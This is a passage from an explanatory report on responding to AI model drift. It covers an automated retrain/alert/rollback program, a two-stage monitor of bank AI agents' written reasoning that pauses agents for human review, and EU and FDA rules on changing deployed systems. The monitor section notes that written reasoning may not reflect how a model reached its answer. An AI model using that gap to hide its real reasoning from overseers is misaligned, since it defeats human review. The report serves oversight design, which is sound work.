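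Suppose that wrongly refusing a refund costs the shop $90 in complaints and lost business, and wrongly granting one costs $30. The shop should grant late refunds if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the limit has changed. The threshold is much higher for an assistant that enforces a maximum drug dose. If wrongly exceeding the limit is 999 times as harmful as wrongly keeping to it, the assistant should keep to it unless the chance that the limit is outdated is above 99.9%.

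When choosing between repairing the system and revising the specification, an organisation should consider the harm to customers or patients, which it may be tempted to leave out because it doesn't pay for it.

Often a third option is better than either, such as passing late requests to a member of staff for a day while someone phones the manager. The shop can also keep a list of the people it refuses and pay them later if the limit turns out to be 45 days, whereas it could hardly ask for money back from people it had refunded. But a refusal isn't fully reversible, because some customers will have thrown the item away by then.

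Returning to an earlier model is reversible as long as both versions remain available. Retraining a model on relabelled data or announcing a new policy to customers is harder to undo, so those steps should wait for better evidence.

### A program that retrains, alerts or rolls back

Software can make some of these choices automatically. In November 2026, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, proposed a program that chooses between retraining a model, alerting a person and going back to the previous version. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

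- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the labels for the new training data have arrived.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

If the detector raises an alarm but another condition fails, the program alerts a person and keeps the current model running. A retrained model first handles a fifth of the cases, then all of them while the old model runs in the background for comparison. As in the refund replay, the comparison counts only the cases that exactly one of the two models gets right, and the new model must get sufficiently more of these right to replace the old one. The program rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one or worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data look corrupted.

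The researchers tested the program on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and readings from insect sensors. All the streams came from real data, but the researchers had inserted changes into five of them. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions.

The program did not beat simpler policies everywhere, as the researchers had expected it to. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a schedule or at every alarm, although other policies tied with it on one stream. At higher penalties, there were four streams where the program beat both of these policies and also beat doing nothing, each within a limited range of penalties. On one stream, for example, that range was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions.

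When retraining required few resources, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, because the stage had rejected many new models that would have done better. On a stream with subtly corrupted data, where rollback should have helped most, the program often rolled back as intended but scored about 26,000 points lower than a policy that retrained at every alarm. One benefit was that, on the five streams with inserted changes, the program retrained before the first change only an eighth to a third as often as that policy did.

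Sadeghian and colleagues used only tables of data with a single right label for each case, and simulated the trial stage. The program also assumes the labels are right, which is a more serious limit for diagnosis. Suppose the refund shop used it with graders who still applied the 30-day rule. The detector would raise an alarm, the labels would be available, and an eight-point fall would be large enough to justify retraining. The program, which has no option to revise the specification, would train a model to refuse late refunds. In the trial, the same graders would score that model higher, so the program would adopt it.

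### A two-stage flag for human review

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposes monitoring AI agents at banks and involving a person before any drastic action. The monitor takes the reasoning an agent writes down before it acts and converts each piece into a list of numbers. It averages the lists from approved test runs to form a baseline, then measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs has moved from it.

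The alarm threshold is set so that normal variation exceeds it at a chosen rate (5% for the riskiest agents). A result above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it is a soft flag, and the agent keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. A larger result is a hard flag, and a soft flag becomes a hard flag if nobody resolves it in time (two days for the riskiest agents). After a hard flag, the bank takes the agent and every agent that depends on it out of service until the flagged agent passes its tests again.

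The monitor separates whether a change deserves a look from whether to stop the agent. But the only test was a simulation of 17 agents that used artificial numbers and no language model. The monitor passed all 10 agents whose reasoning had not changed and gave hard flags to the other seven. It gave no soft flags, so the simulation did not test the stage in which a person decides. The changes were also easy to detect, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold.

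In the simulation, a common method of setting the threshold caused many false alarms. The method splits the approved runs into two halves and measures how far apart they are. With 500 approved runs, each half has 250, so the halves' averages vary less than an average of 100 new runs. The resulting threshold was so tight that it flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents when nothing had changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid this by drawing samples of the same sizes as those used in real monitoring.

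Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The monitor also uses the approved runs as its standard, so it could flag a refund assistant that began to reason from a newly approved 45-day limit. The reviewer should therefore check the rule as well as the reasoning.

### What EU law asks when a system or its purpose changes

Some changes to an AI system also have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets these requirements.

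A later change may require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its "intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use.

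*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives examples of changes that may count as substantial modifications. In one, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the past year's applications, or a vendor replacing the underlying model, would count. That depends partly on how many changes the provider planned for in the first assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider assessed and documented in advance don't count.

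Another of Schnurr's examples shows a gap in this approach. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff if patients get worse afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's estimates. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the new estimates may make the second system's alarms less reliable. The two systems together may have become less safe even though neither has had a substantial modification.

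The definition also requires a change to the AI system itself, so there is no modification if the world changes while the system and its stated purpose stay the same. Providers would have to notice the problem through the monitoring the Act expects of them after release.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the EU's 2026 amendments (EUR-Lex), the original provider must then share technical documents and known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

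Amendments postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 96*).

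The refund shop can change its limit without any of this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service agents that process refunds as subject to the Act's transparency rules and to data protection law, but as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. It also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. For such an agent, the records needed for diagnosis are also legally necessary.

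### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new FDA review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

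This kind of plan works better for repairing a system than for revising its purpose. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a sepsis model on recent patients and release the new version only if it reached a stated accuracy. But measuring that accuracy requires a definition of sepsis, which experts may replace after the FDA has approved the plan. Each update could then pass its test while bringing the model closer to an outdated target, so the manufacturer would also have to check whether the plan's definition was still right.
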